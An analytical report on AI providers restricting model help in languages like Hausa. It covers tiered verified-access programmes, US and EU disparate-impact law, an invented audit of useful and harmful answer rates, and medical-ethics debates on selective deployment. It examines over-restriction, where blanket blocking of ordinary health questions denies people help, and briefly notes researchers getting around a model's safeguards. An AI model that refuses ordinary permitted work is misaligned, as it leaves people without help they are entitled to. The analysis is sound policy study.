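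People without approval can still use the public models for ordinary secure programming. But these models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Approved users give up some privacy because they must generally let Anthropic keep their data for monitoring.

### Access outside the United States

The rules for users in other countries changed several times in 2026:

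- In April, the first Glasswing group was "heavily weighted toward large U.S. firms", as Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, put it.
- On 2 June, Anthropic announced the 150 new partners, based in more than 15 countries.
- On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered even its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.
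- On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations have Mythos 5 back. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.
- The next version, Mythos 5.1, also started with US organisations only, as tbreak reported.
- On 6 October, Anthropic opened applications for the three tiers, which include Mythos models. The published rules set no condition of nationality, though this doesn't show how many foreign applicants succeed.

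*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions.

The June order came after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws. A clinic in Kano that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight because of a dispute about software security in another country. Any clinic that depends on special access needs a plan for how it will work if that access ends.

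### Purpose and language

Cyber tiers separate users by their likely purpose. A power company that asks how to break into a control system is probably testing its own, while an anonymous user who asks the same thing may not be. A user's language doesn't indicate their purpose. The mother in northern Nigeria and a nurse in a clinic both want the child to get the right dose.

The clinic, by contrast, would qualify because its nurses can spot a wrong dose before the child swallows it. This resembles the requirement that a defender be able to use a tool securely. But under this test, the provider has no reason to treat people who don't qualify as suspects.

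Fable 5's practice of sending blocked requests to a weaker model is also unsuitable here. It makes sense when the danger is that a model can provide too much information about attacks, but a weaker model would probably increase the risk of a wrong dose, as the small models' results in Hausa suggest. The mother would be better off with a prepared answer.

A user's purpose matters for preventing misuse, but their language doesn't reveal it. A provider can ask for proof of identity and profession before helping with dangerous biology in any language. Anthropic runs a separate verification programme for life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A Hausa-speaking biologist could apply on the same terms as an English-speaking one.

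### A scheme for clinics

Suppose a provider's public service in Hausa helps with letters and homework but doesn't give drug doses. It offers full service to clinics, aid organisations and universities that work in Hausa and can check what the model writes. For a clinic in Kano, the scheme could work like this (the details and figures are invented):

1. The clinic applies. It names a person in charge, describes the questions it expects and says which nurses will read the answers. If it isn't registered with the health authorities, a known hospital or aid organisation can vouch for it.
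2. The provider checks these facts within a fixed time. Anthropic aims for two days for its lowest cyber tier. If the provider says no, it gives a reason, and someone outside the company can hear an appeal.
3. Both sides agree on what the provider will record, who may read it and when it will delete it. The clinic tells patients about this and removes their names. The provider pays for the nurses' time.
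4. For the first 300 medical questions, a nurse reads each answer before the patient gets it and marks whether it is harmful under the treatment guidelines. At two minutes an answer, this takes ten hours.
5. If the results are good enough, patients can text the service directly. Nurses then read a random sample each month, along with every answer that a patient complains about.
6. After six months, the provider and the clinic review the results and decide whether to continue, add other topics or stop.

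The break-even failure rate in the earlier example was 2.4 percent. If the nurses find two harmful answers among the 300, the 95 percent upper limit is about 2.1 percent, so the clinic can go ahead. A third harmful answer would raise the limit to about 2.6 percent, which is too high for the clinic to go ahead.

Even a model with an acceptable failure rate of 1 in 100 answers would pass this test only 42 percent of the time. If the nurses read 600 answers and allow up to eight harmful ones, that model would pass about 85 percent of the time. The larger test is just as strict with a model at the 2.4 percent threshold, which would pass less than 5 percent of the time, so it is worth paying for another ten hours.

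The scheme also produces answers to questions that patients really ask, graded by people who know both Hausa and medicine, which most of the published tests lack. The patients' own wording matters because a model that answers a nurse's question well may still fail when a mother asks about the same child. The nurse might write that a child of 12 kilos has malaria and can't drink, while a worried mother would leave out the weight and perhaps the danger sign.

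### Who gets left out

The mother can't apply to the scheme herself, because she has no nurse to check the answer. If her nearest clinic hasn't joined, she gets the limited service.

Even skilled individuals get less access than organisations in the cyber programmes. Anthropic admits them only to its lowest tier. OpenAI lets them apply only for Blue, which does not reduce refusals on its GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI also requires them to be at least 18 and to have a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks a government identity document as well.

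Identity checks exclude people without the right documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company accepts original government photo IDs from most countries, such as passports and national identity cards. It refuses photocopies, digital documents, student cards and temporary paper documents. An asylum seeker whose only document is a temporary paper permit would fail the check, and an aid worker whose passport is at an embassy might fail too.

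Some people fail verification for no good reason. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still being rejected. The researcher says that Anthropic had approved them immediately and that OpenAI's support staff said they could do nothing. This is one person's account, but OpenAI has acknowledged a separate technical error in its verification process that caused some individual users to lose access, and it asked them to apply again.

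A provider can avoid most of these problems by checking the clinic instead of its patients. The mother could then text the clinic's service without showing a passport. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar approach that Anthropic took in August. Partner companies build Mythos 5 into security products, whose users receive a finished repair for their software but can't instruct the model themselves.

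The language scheme would have to be more generous than the cyber programmes about letting approved users share access. OpenAI forbids approved users to pass Daybreak on to outsiders. Anthropic asks for a separate application for each product and doesn't yet accept products that let customers instruct the model. These rules make sense when the outsider might be an attacker, but the language scheme would be of little use to a clinic's patients if they couldn't ask the model their own questions.

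Even so, the scheme helps people only if a participating organisation serves them, and only on the subjects that organisation covers. A farmer with a question about a contract may not find a legal clinic that has joined.

### Who decides

Selective access also gives the provider a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and points out that both companies make money from the access they ration. A security company that is turned away may have to compete with rivals that have a much better tool. OpenAI says buying its products doesn't guarantee approval, but it still decides who gets access.

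For language restrictions, neglect is probably a bigger danger than favouritism, because few companies will lobby for better answers in a language like Hausa. A provider could admit three well-known aid organisations, announce the scheme and leave everyone else's applications unread. A public target for reply times and a right of appeal to an outside body would make such neglect harder to hide.

Critics also worry about poorer countries. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that tiers can widen the gap between rich organisations and poor ones, such as schools and water utilities, which often face attacks and can't afford good defences. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, the Financial Times named about 15 countries with new Glasswing partners in June. None was in Africa or Latin America, and all but India were rich. The list came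 from an unnamed source and may be incomplete.

Ee and Kraprayoon concede that managed access divides the world into those who have access and those who don't, and makes it harder for outsiders to check what companies say about their models. They defend it because freely downloadable models have tended to trail the best ones by about eight months, and defenders can use that time to repair their software before attackers have the same tools. But they think access alone does little for a hospital without security staff, and they want governments to pay for tools and for engineers to install them, including in allied countries.

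Anthropic replies that its partners protect many people who have no access themselves. Most of the organisations it added in June provide critical infrastructure to countries beyond their own. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering free security scans to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. It had already set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure such code.

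This is a good reply for widely used software, because a repair protects everyone who installs it, wherever they are. It is weaker for a hospital that runs its own old system and has nobody to install repairs. It is weakest for languages, because a correct dose sent to one clinic's patient doesn't help a mother in the next town. A record of how often the model was right can help her, so the clinic's agreement should require the provider to publish those results and use them in deciding what the public gets.

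## Testing a restriction for disparate impact

A provider that restricts its model in Hausa because it has no Hausa reviewers burdens Hausa speakers without meaning to treat them worse. American lawyers use the term "disparate impact" for a disproportionate burden that a neutral rule places on a protected group, whatever the intention behind it. In 2025 and 2026 the US government removed much of this concept from federal enforcement, and the laws that use it may never have applied to most chatbots. The method that courts developed is still a good way for a provider to check its own restriction.

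### Griggs and the three-step test

In the 1960s Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, made a high school diploma and a general intelligence test conditions for its better jobs. The requirements were the same for everyone, but they excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the work. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

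Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, describes how a case now proceeds:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
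3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For a restriction on Hausa, the burden is the help Hausa speakers lose, the justification is safety, and the alternative might be translation or a prepared answer.

A rule that names Hausa treats languages differently. But neither Title VII of the Civil Rights Act nor Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes, lists language as a protected characteristic, though both list national origin. A legal challenge to a language restriction therefore depends on whether burdening speakers of a language counts as burdening people of a national origin.

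### How language came to stand for national origin

In the early 1970s, San Francisco's public schools taught about 1,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry in English, which they didn't speak. These pupils had the same teachers and books as everyone else but no extra help. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough. The Legal Defense Fund (2025), a civil rights organisation, explains that schools receiving federal money had to take active steps so that these pupils could participate in lessons. The Court relied on Title VI and on federal rules that prohibited discriminatory effects as well as aims. Because the pupils who couldn't follow the lessons were of Chinese origin, ignoring their language meant excluding them by origin.

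*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) greatly weakened that reasoning. Alabama gave its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval, a Spanish speaker, sued over the effect on people born abroad. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that regulations against unequal effects were valid, but held that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination and that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations. From then on, only the federal government could use Title VI to challenge an English-only rule purely for its effects.

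Executive Order 13166, issued in 2000, also directed agencies to secure "meaningful access" for people whose English was limited because of their national origin, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies*. President Trump rescinded the order in March 2025 and made English the official language.

The Justice Department then changed its view of language. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the department's new guidance treats language and national origin as separate and considers it rare for one to be a cover for the other. The Washington Examiner quotes the department's standard, under which a language rule is a proxy for national origin only if it is "unexplainable on grounds other than" national-origin discrimination. If a provider restricts a model's help in Hausa because nobody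 has tested the model in that language, the restriction has another explanation, so it would pass. The Century Foundation, a think tank critical of the change, points out that the department acknowledges in the guidance that the executive branch and the Supreme Court agreed on the older view for decades.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The broader campaign against disparate impact began the following month:

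- On 23 April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".
- On 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the ban on discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations.
- On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional.
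- On 11 June, the Department of Transportation made the same change as the Justice Department to its own Title VI regulations.
- On 12 June, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) answered that question in the negative for lending.
- In July, the departments of Labor, Education, and Health and Human Services changed their Title VI regulations too. Homeland Security withdrew its guidance on serving people with limited English.

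The government's main legal argument is that a regulation can't forbid what the statute allows. If Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Court held in *Sandoval*, then an agency has no authority to punish unintended effects.

The Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument is that organisations facing liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race to avoid it. Its example is New Haven, whose fire department gave a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better, and promoted nobody. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court sided with the firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion. The government also objects to the cost of compliance. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) will still consider unequal results as evidence when it investigates intentional discrimination.

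Critics reply that much unfair treatment happens without anyone intending it. The National Health Law Program, in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, warns that unequal effects in health care will become harder to find and correct, and objects that the public had no chance to comment on the rule. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, add that a test of intent works especially badly for AI because a model has no intentions and a complex system offers little evidence of what its makers intended. They also think the Constitution need not, and should not, block efforts to find and repair racial inequality.

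It is hard to say how much protection disappeared in practice. The Justice Department calls its past enforcement of these regulations "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of its grant recipients from 2020 to 2024, and doesn't know how many concerned effects alone. But the department also complains that the regulations made recipients pay to look for unequal effects, and the critics valued the regulations because they made recipients look.

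For language restrictions, the critics have the stronger argument about intent, because a company can give Hausa speakers half the help that English speakers get without anyone intending it. The constitutional worry is also weaker here than in hiring. A company can test and improve a model in Hausa without sorting users by race, and the Justice Department itself says that language is not interchangeable with race or national origin.

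### What the changes left in place

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions don't bind the courts. Title VII still contains the three-step test. The Supreme Court has also recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and under federal laws on age and disability. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive too. Experts in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) therefore advise employers to keep checking for unequal effects.

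If courts accepted the June opinion, it would still make the surviving test much easier for defendants to pass. An employer would have to show only that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Almost any safety restriction would meet that standard, including one based on no evidence about Hausa.

Protection against unequal effects has weakened most under Title VI. Private plaintiffs lost the ability to sue over such effects in 2001, and the agencies have now given up their own power to act on them. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, says that people with such claims against federally funded bodies are "effectively without recourse under Title VI". The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 still separately requires schools to act to overcome pupils' language barriers.

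### European law

European law is more explicit about language. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, among other grounds. However, Article 51 limits the Charter to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. The EU's Court of Justice applied Article 21 to a private employer in *Egenberger* (2018), a dispute about religion, but an EU directive already covered that dispute. No EU directive bans language discrimination in general.

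The European law most likely to apply to a private chatbot is the Race Equality Directive of 2000. It covers health care, education, and the goods and services that companies offer to the public. It prohibits what Europeans call indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary.

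In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district to stop tampering, but at eye level elsewhere. The Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the company could have prevented tampering in a less burdensome way. A court could similarly ask whether a chatbot provider could prevent harmful answers in a less burdensome way than limiting its help in some languages.

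The claimant would first have to connect language to ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court named language as one of several marks of an ethnic group, but held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. A challenge to a restriction on Hausa might pass or fail this step depending on who speaks it in the country concerned.

### The chatbot and the hospital

In the United States, most of the relevant laws apply only to particular activities or to recipients of federal money. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions to the public is not acting as its users' employer, landlord or lender, and it may receive no federal funding. Title VI protects only a "person in the United States", so the mother in northern Nigeria could not rely on it even if the provider received federal funding.

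State law may go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers businesses generally and lists "primary language" among its protected characteristics. But a violation usually requires intentional discrimination, and the Act doesn't make businesses offer services in languages other than English unless another law does. It is unclear how the Act would apply to a company that deliberately limits its chatbot's answers in Hausa when the chatbot could give fuller ones.

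A hospital in Houston that uses the same chatbot to talk to patients faces more legal risk. If it takes federal money, Title VI still forbids it to discriminate intentionally, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also bars national-origin discrimination in its health programmes, as LeadingAge explains. The 2024 regulations under Section 1557 require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical text. A court has since struck down some of their provisions on sex discrimination, but HHS announced in June 2026 that the core protections remained in effect. A state benefits office with federal funding also has duties under Title VI.

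So a restriction that is lawful for the provider can cause legal trouble for its customer. If the chatbot stops answering health questions in Hausa, the hospital needs another way to reach those patients, and the alternatives may be poor. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) reports that more than 27 million people in the country have limited English, and that public services relied too much on machine translation and untrained interpreters, including patients' own children. The provider should therefore tell customers which languages it restricts and when a restriction changes.

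### Running the test as an audit

A provider can put its own restriction through the three steps whatever the law requires. It begins by giving the model the same questions in English and Hausa and having fluent speakers judge how many of the answers are useful. Suppose that with full service 90 percent are useful in English and 60 percent in Hausa. (All the rates in this example are invented.) The usual measure of impact is the ratio of the two:

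$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{useful-answer rate in Hausa}}{\text{useful-answer rate in English}} = \frac{60}{90} \approx 0.67$$

If the provider blocks health questions in Hausa, the rate falls to 45 percent and the ratio to 0.50. If it answers through translation and attaches a warning, the rate rises to 75 percent and the ratio to 0.83.

Employers usually compare such a ratio with four-fifths, or 0.8. A panel advising California's employment regulator chose this figure in the early 1970s, and four federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, enforcers generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact, though the employer can still justify it. The National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces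 Title VII, planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its part of the guidelines.

Translation with a warning passes this rule of thumb, while full service and blocking both fail. But no theory supports choosing a threshold of 0.8 over 0.75 or 0.85, and a provider that relies on the rule can go wrong in several ways.

Small samples leave the ratio uncertain. If reviewers grade 100 answers in each language and find 90 useful in one and 75 in the other, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.95. Even with 1,000 answers in each language, the range would be about 0.80 to 0.87, which only just clears the threshold.

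Comparing success rates can hide a large difference in failure rates. If 99 percent of answers are useful in English and 96 percent in Hausa, the ratio of success rates is 0.97, which looks acceptable, but Hausa speakers get a useless answer four times as often as English speakers.

The provider could raise the ratio for full service to 0.8 by cutting the English rate to 75 percent, but that would help nobody.

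The ratio also combines two causes. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), non-white workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most of the better jobs went to white people. The Supreme Court asked which hiring practice was responsible. A provider should be equally specific. Of the 45-point gap between English and the blocked Hausa service, 30 points existed before the restriction because the model is worse in Hausa, and the block added the other 15. Lifting the block would leave most of the gap, so the provider also needs to improve the model.

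### Counting harmful answers too

A disparate impact test for employment treats getting the job as good for the applicant, but a chatbot's answer may be bad for the person who gets it. Full service in Hausa, like a restriction, can therefore burden Hausa speakers, by giving them more harmful answers than English speakers get. A provider would miss this burden if it measured only useful answers, and would conclude that it should refuse to answer in Hausa if it measured only harmful ones.

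The table adds invented rates of harmful answers to the example. The reviewers judge everything the user sees, including any warning. The remaining answers, such as refusals, are neither useful nor harmful. The last option uses prepared answers for common health questions and translation for all other questions.

| Service | Useful | Impact ratio | Harmful | Net value per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
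| English | 90% | | 1% | +50 |
| Hausa, full service | 60% | 0.67 | 4% | −100 |
| Hausa, health questions blocked | 45% | 0.50 | 1% | +5 |
| Hausa, translation with a warning | 75% | 0.83 | 2% | −5 |
| Hausa, translation and prepared health answers | 70% | 0.78 | 1% | +30 |

The net value uses the earlier assumption that a harmful answer costs 40 times what a useful one is worth.

The provider should look for an alternative that improves one rate without worsening the other. Translation with a warning is better than full service on both rates, so there is no case for full service. Translation isn't clearly better than blocking, because it gives many more useful answers but twice as many harmful ones. Under the third step of Title VII's disparate-impact test, it would probably not count as an equally effective alternative to blocking.

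Compared with blocking, prepared answers raise the useful rate from 45 to 70 percent with no increase in harm. A provider that knew this would have no good defence for continuing to block health questions. Prepared answers also have the highest net value of the four options, although their ratio of 0.78 fails the four-fifths rule, which translation with a warning passes. Where no alternative raises the useful rate without increasing harm, the provider has to weigh harm against help.

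The rates of harmful answers are harder to measure than the rates of useful ones. Reviewers would have to grade about 2,300 answers from each version of the service to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between harmful-answer rates of 1 and 2 percent. They would need only about 420 from each to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 1 and 4 percent.

If the worry is that the model will help with weapons, the harm from that help counts only as a justification for the restriction. The restriction's burden is measured by the number of innocent questions the filter blocks.

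### When the provider caused the gap

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) how software can produce unequal results that nobody intended. Developers decide what the system should predict, which examples it should learn from, how to label them and which details about people to include, and each choice can put a group at a disadvantage. Barocas and Selbst doubted that Title VII would catch much of this, because an employer could often defend a model by showing that it predicted something relevant to the job.

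Language restrictions have a similar weakness. The provider justifies them by saying it can't verify the model's safety in Hausa, but that is partly because it hired reviewers for a dozen other languages and none for Hausa. An auditor who treats the lack of tests as fixed will always approve the restriction. The provider should have to record what testing would cost, what it has spent on comparable languages, and why it hasn't tested Hausa. If a few hundred graded answers would settle whether the restriction is needed, paying for them is the less burdensome alternative.

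Banks and colleagues also point out that a model can satisfy one measure of fairness and fail another. It might select people from two groups at the same rate but make more mistakes about one of them. Where the groups really differ in whatever the model predicts, careful design cannot equalise every measure, and disparate-impact law gives little guidance on which to prefer. The useful and harmful rates in the Hausa audit can conflict in the same way. But much of that conflict comes from the model's poor Hausa, which the provider can improve through better training, unlike a difference between two groups of people. That could raise the useful rate and lower the harmful one together.

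They also expect AI to burden groups that no law names. One such group would be speakers of a neighbouring dialect that the software keeps mislabelling as Hausa. These speakers may not share a national origin, and an audit that sorts users by the software's own language labels would count them as Hausa speakers. To find them, the provider has to ask a sample of restricted users which language they were writing in.

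## When leaving a group out is justified

An audit can show that a restriction disadvantages Hausa speakers more than anyone else, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. Medical ethicists have debated a similar question, because diagnostic software often works worse for groups that supplied little of its training data. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, compare three responses. A developer can delay the software until it works for everyone, release it to everyone once it works for most, or choose selective deployment, which means releasing it for now only to the groups it works for.

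### Two medical cases

Researchers at Cambridge built a tool that predicts how well different treatments will work for a breast cancer patient. They used records from almost a million women and no men. About 100 women get the disease for every man who does, so there is little data on men, and biological differences make it risky to apply the women's results to them. The tool therefore leaves men out, even though men who get breast cancer are 35 percent more likely than women to die of it.

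Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the decision in four steps:

1. Women with breast cancer need good predictions now. The disease kills almost 45,000 people a year in the United States.
2. Leaving men out doesn't make them worse off, because they keep the care they already had.
3. Including men could harm them, since predictions based on so little data could point to the wrong treatment. It could also make the tool less accurate for women.
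4. Making so many women wait in order to keep them level with a few men would sacrifice too much for equality.

Skin cancer is a harder case, because the people left out also belong to a group that medicine has long treated unjustly. In 2021 Google released DermAssist, a phone app for identifying skin conditions, to people of all skin tones in Europe. The darkest skin type on the standard scale accounted for 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model and one of the 4,146 used to check it. The model covered 26 conditions, so for many of them it had no example from the darkest skin.

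Google said it had gathered more data before the launch, but there is no public record of how well the app worked in use. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore consider a hypothetical case in which the app helped light-skinned people but harmed dark-skinned people, for instance by classifying their melanomas as harmless, and ask what Google should have done.

They arrive at selective deployment by rejecting the two alternatives. Releasing the AI to everyone would mean accepting harm to dark-skinned patients in order to help others. Delaying it for everyone would deny light-skinned patients, who get melanoma about 30 times as often, help that Google knew how to give.

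Vandersluis and Savulescu distinguish this from turning dark-skinned patients away from an emergency room, which would plainly be racist. They argue that a hospital can admit those patients by changing its policy, but no policy change can produce an accurate diagnosis from data that nobody has. They concede that the distinction isn't sharp, since the data may be missing only because nobody tried to reach the patients.

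Their defence of selective deployment comes with conditions:

- Including the group would do it more harm than good. If the app raised many false alarms but still got more dark-skinned people to a specialist in time, Google should offer it to them and tell them how accurate it is for their skin.
- The people left out keep the care they had and get easier access to doctors.
- The developer says publicly why it left them out and when it expects to include them.
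- It gathers the missing data urgently.

They add that exclusion is easier to defend when the data can't be collected soon, as with a rare disease.

### Levelling down

The fourth step in the breast cancer argument relies on an objection to levelling down, which means making groups equal by leaving the better-off worse off while helping no one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) shows how software developers level down unintentionally.

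They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white ones. The developer can change some of its least certain "low risk" verdicts for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually any further change would cause too many false alarms, and a gap in detection rates remains. Many standard fairness methods close it by changing some white patients' verdicts from high risk to low. The detection rates then match, but more white patients have undiagnosed cancer and no Black patient is better off.

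Mittelstadt and colleagues object to making a model worse for the better-off group when that isn't needed to benefit the worse-off group. Their reasoning also applies to delaying a model. Suppose a provider holds back its English service until it has tested Hausa, but the tests would have taken just as long anyway. English speakers lose months of help and Hausa speakers gain nothing, which is levelling down. But if the provider hires Hausa reviewers only because its English launch depends on them, the delay does help Hausa speakers, and the objection is no longer enough to rule it out.

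Their alternative is "levelling up", in which a developer sets a minimum standard for every group and improves the system until each group reaches it. A provider could set the same maximum rate of harmful answers for every language and release the model in each language once it meets that limit, without waiting for the others.

### The priority view

When a delay helps some people and harms others, we need a way to weigh the benefits against the harms. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed the priority view, on which benefits count for more the worse off their recipients are, though this extra weight is limited. Vandersluis and Savulescu use it to explain why they would give dark-skinned patients priority but not make everyone else wait. On this view, equality has no value in itself, so levelling down achieves nothing.

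Suppose a delay does speed up testing. In this invented example, the provider holds back its model for three months from a billion people whose languages it has already tested. As a result, 50 million speakers of one untested language get a safe service 21 months sooner. The first group loses 250 million person-years of help, and the second gains about 88 million. To justify the delay, a year of help for someone in the second group would have to count nearly three times as much as a year for someone in the first. If the same delay brought forward the service in ten such languages, the gain would be about 875 million person-years, and the delay would be worthwhile even if everyone's help counted equally.

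So the priority view can justify a short delay for a fixed list of large languages, but not a wait for all 7,000 languages, because that wait would never end and the worst-off would get nothing from it.

In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) use screening for diabetic eye disease to show where different theories of justice agree. Trained staff detect 90 percent of severe cases in every group. An algorithm detects 97 percent in one ethnic group and 100 percent in the others. The algorithm creates an inequality but leaves everyone better off, and the theories disagree about whether anything is wrong.

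Suppose the algorithm detects only 89 percent of cases in that group, missing 110 people where the staff would have missed 100. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that using it on everyone would be wrong under every reasonable theory, from egalitarian to libertarian, because the group could have kept the staff.

The verdict depends on whether the algorithm does better or worse than the care people would otherwise get. The gap between groups is larger at 89 percent than at 97, but a large gap alone would not make the algorithm harmful. A provider should likewise compare its model's Hausa answers with the help Hausa speakers could otherwise get. Comparing them with the model's English answers shows how much the model needs to improve, but not whether Hausa speakers would be better off without it.

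### Objections to selective deployment

Some people object that the better-off should not benefit first. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that applying this principle without exception would mean denying women the breast cancer tool until it worked for men. Limiting the principle to victims of past injustice would not avoid the problem. Men of African descent get breast cancer more often than white men, so well-off women would still have to wait until the tool worked for those men. This reply defeats an absolute ban, but it doesn't show how large the benefit must be to justify leaving a group out.

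Past injustice may also have caused the gap in the data. Dark-skinned patients have had less access to health care and have reasons to distrust medical research, so researchers have fewer records of them. Vandersluis and Savulescu answer that a wrong diagnosis harms a patient whatever the reason for it, and that improved care and new data are a better remedy than a faulty app. A wrong dose given in Hausa likewise harms the patient whatever the reason for it. But the cause of the gap still affects who should pay to close it. A provider that never hired Hausa reviewers has a stronger duty to pay than one that tried to hire them and failed.

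They also point out that if companies may release a version for the majority with a vague promise to include everyone later, they have less reason to include minorities from the start. They propose that regulators check that there is a good scientific reason for the exclusion and that the company carries out its plan on time. Without a regulator who does this for languages, inclusion depends on the provider keeping its promise.

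Small groups may also be left out permanently. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept this for the very smallest groups, which may always need human services instead. For other groups, they want developers to keep gathering data even when each additional person costs more to include, and to accept higher costs for more disadvantaged groups. Relying on human services works less well for languages, because a community of 50,000 people may have neither a tested chatbot nor a doctor who speaks its language.

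The strongest objection to selective deployment is that the company could pay for the missing data. Vandersluis and Savulescu note that Google was worth $1.5 trillion and could presumably have afforded representative samples. They then assume, for the sake of argument, that money alone couldn't solve the problem quickly. That assumption is plausible for a rare cancer but not for Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers. In the invented clinic scheme, a nurse graded 300 answers in ten hours. The argument for selective deployment can therefore justify a delay while a provider hires reviewers and runs the tests, but not years of inaction.

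Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), including Vandersluis, narrow the argument further in *Generalization*. They warn that exclusion is harder to defend when a group is defined by social and cultural factors instead of biological ones, because it may continue past neglect. Men's hormones would complicate breast cancer predictions even in a fair world, whereas Hausa reviewers are lacking because of how companies spend money. Goetz and colleagues also want anyone the software excludes to see an expert clinician, so that they get an equivalent standard of care.

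Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, propose adjusting a tool instead of withholding it. Their example is a bowel cancer test that measures blood in the stool. Women with the disease tend to have less blood in their samples, so a single cut-off misses more of their cancers. England refers everyone above 120 micrograms per gram for further examination, whereas Sweden uses 80 for men and 40 for women. Sweden's cut-offs made detection more equal but led to more examinations that found nothing. Abdulrahman and Trengove recommend this approach when developers know that a tool misses cases in a group, the follow-up carries little risk, and a clinician checks the result. Both work in the AI division of the drug company GSK, as does Vandersluis, with whom they disagree.

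A chatbot could send Hausa-speaking mothers to a clinic for milder symptoms than it would English-speaking mothers. Detecting a dangerous fever justifies risking an unnecessary trip if the clinic is an hour away, but if it is two days away, the provider needs better evidence that the model is missing cases.

### Pregnant women and drug trials

The history of drug trials shows how long a protective exclusion can last. The drug thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children, according to *Ethics, regulation, and beyond*. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended keeping women who could become pregnant out of the earliest trials of new drugs.

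The FDA's *Gender Studies in Product Development* explains that the recommendation applied only until researchers had studied a drug's effects on reproduction and had some evidence that it worked. Women with life-threatening diseases were exempt. But women's health groups argued that the recommendation also kept women out of later trials and might be affecting even those who were exempt. Critics objected that the FDA had assumed women couldn't avoid becoming pregnant, and had decided on their behalf that protecting a fetus outweighed all their other interests.

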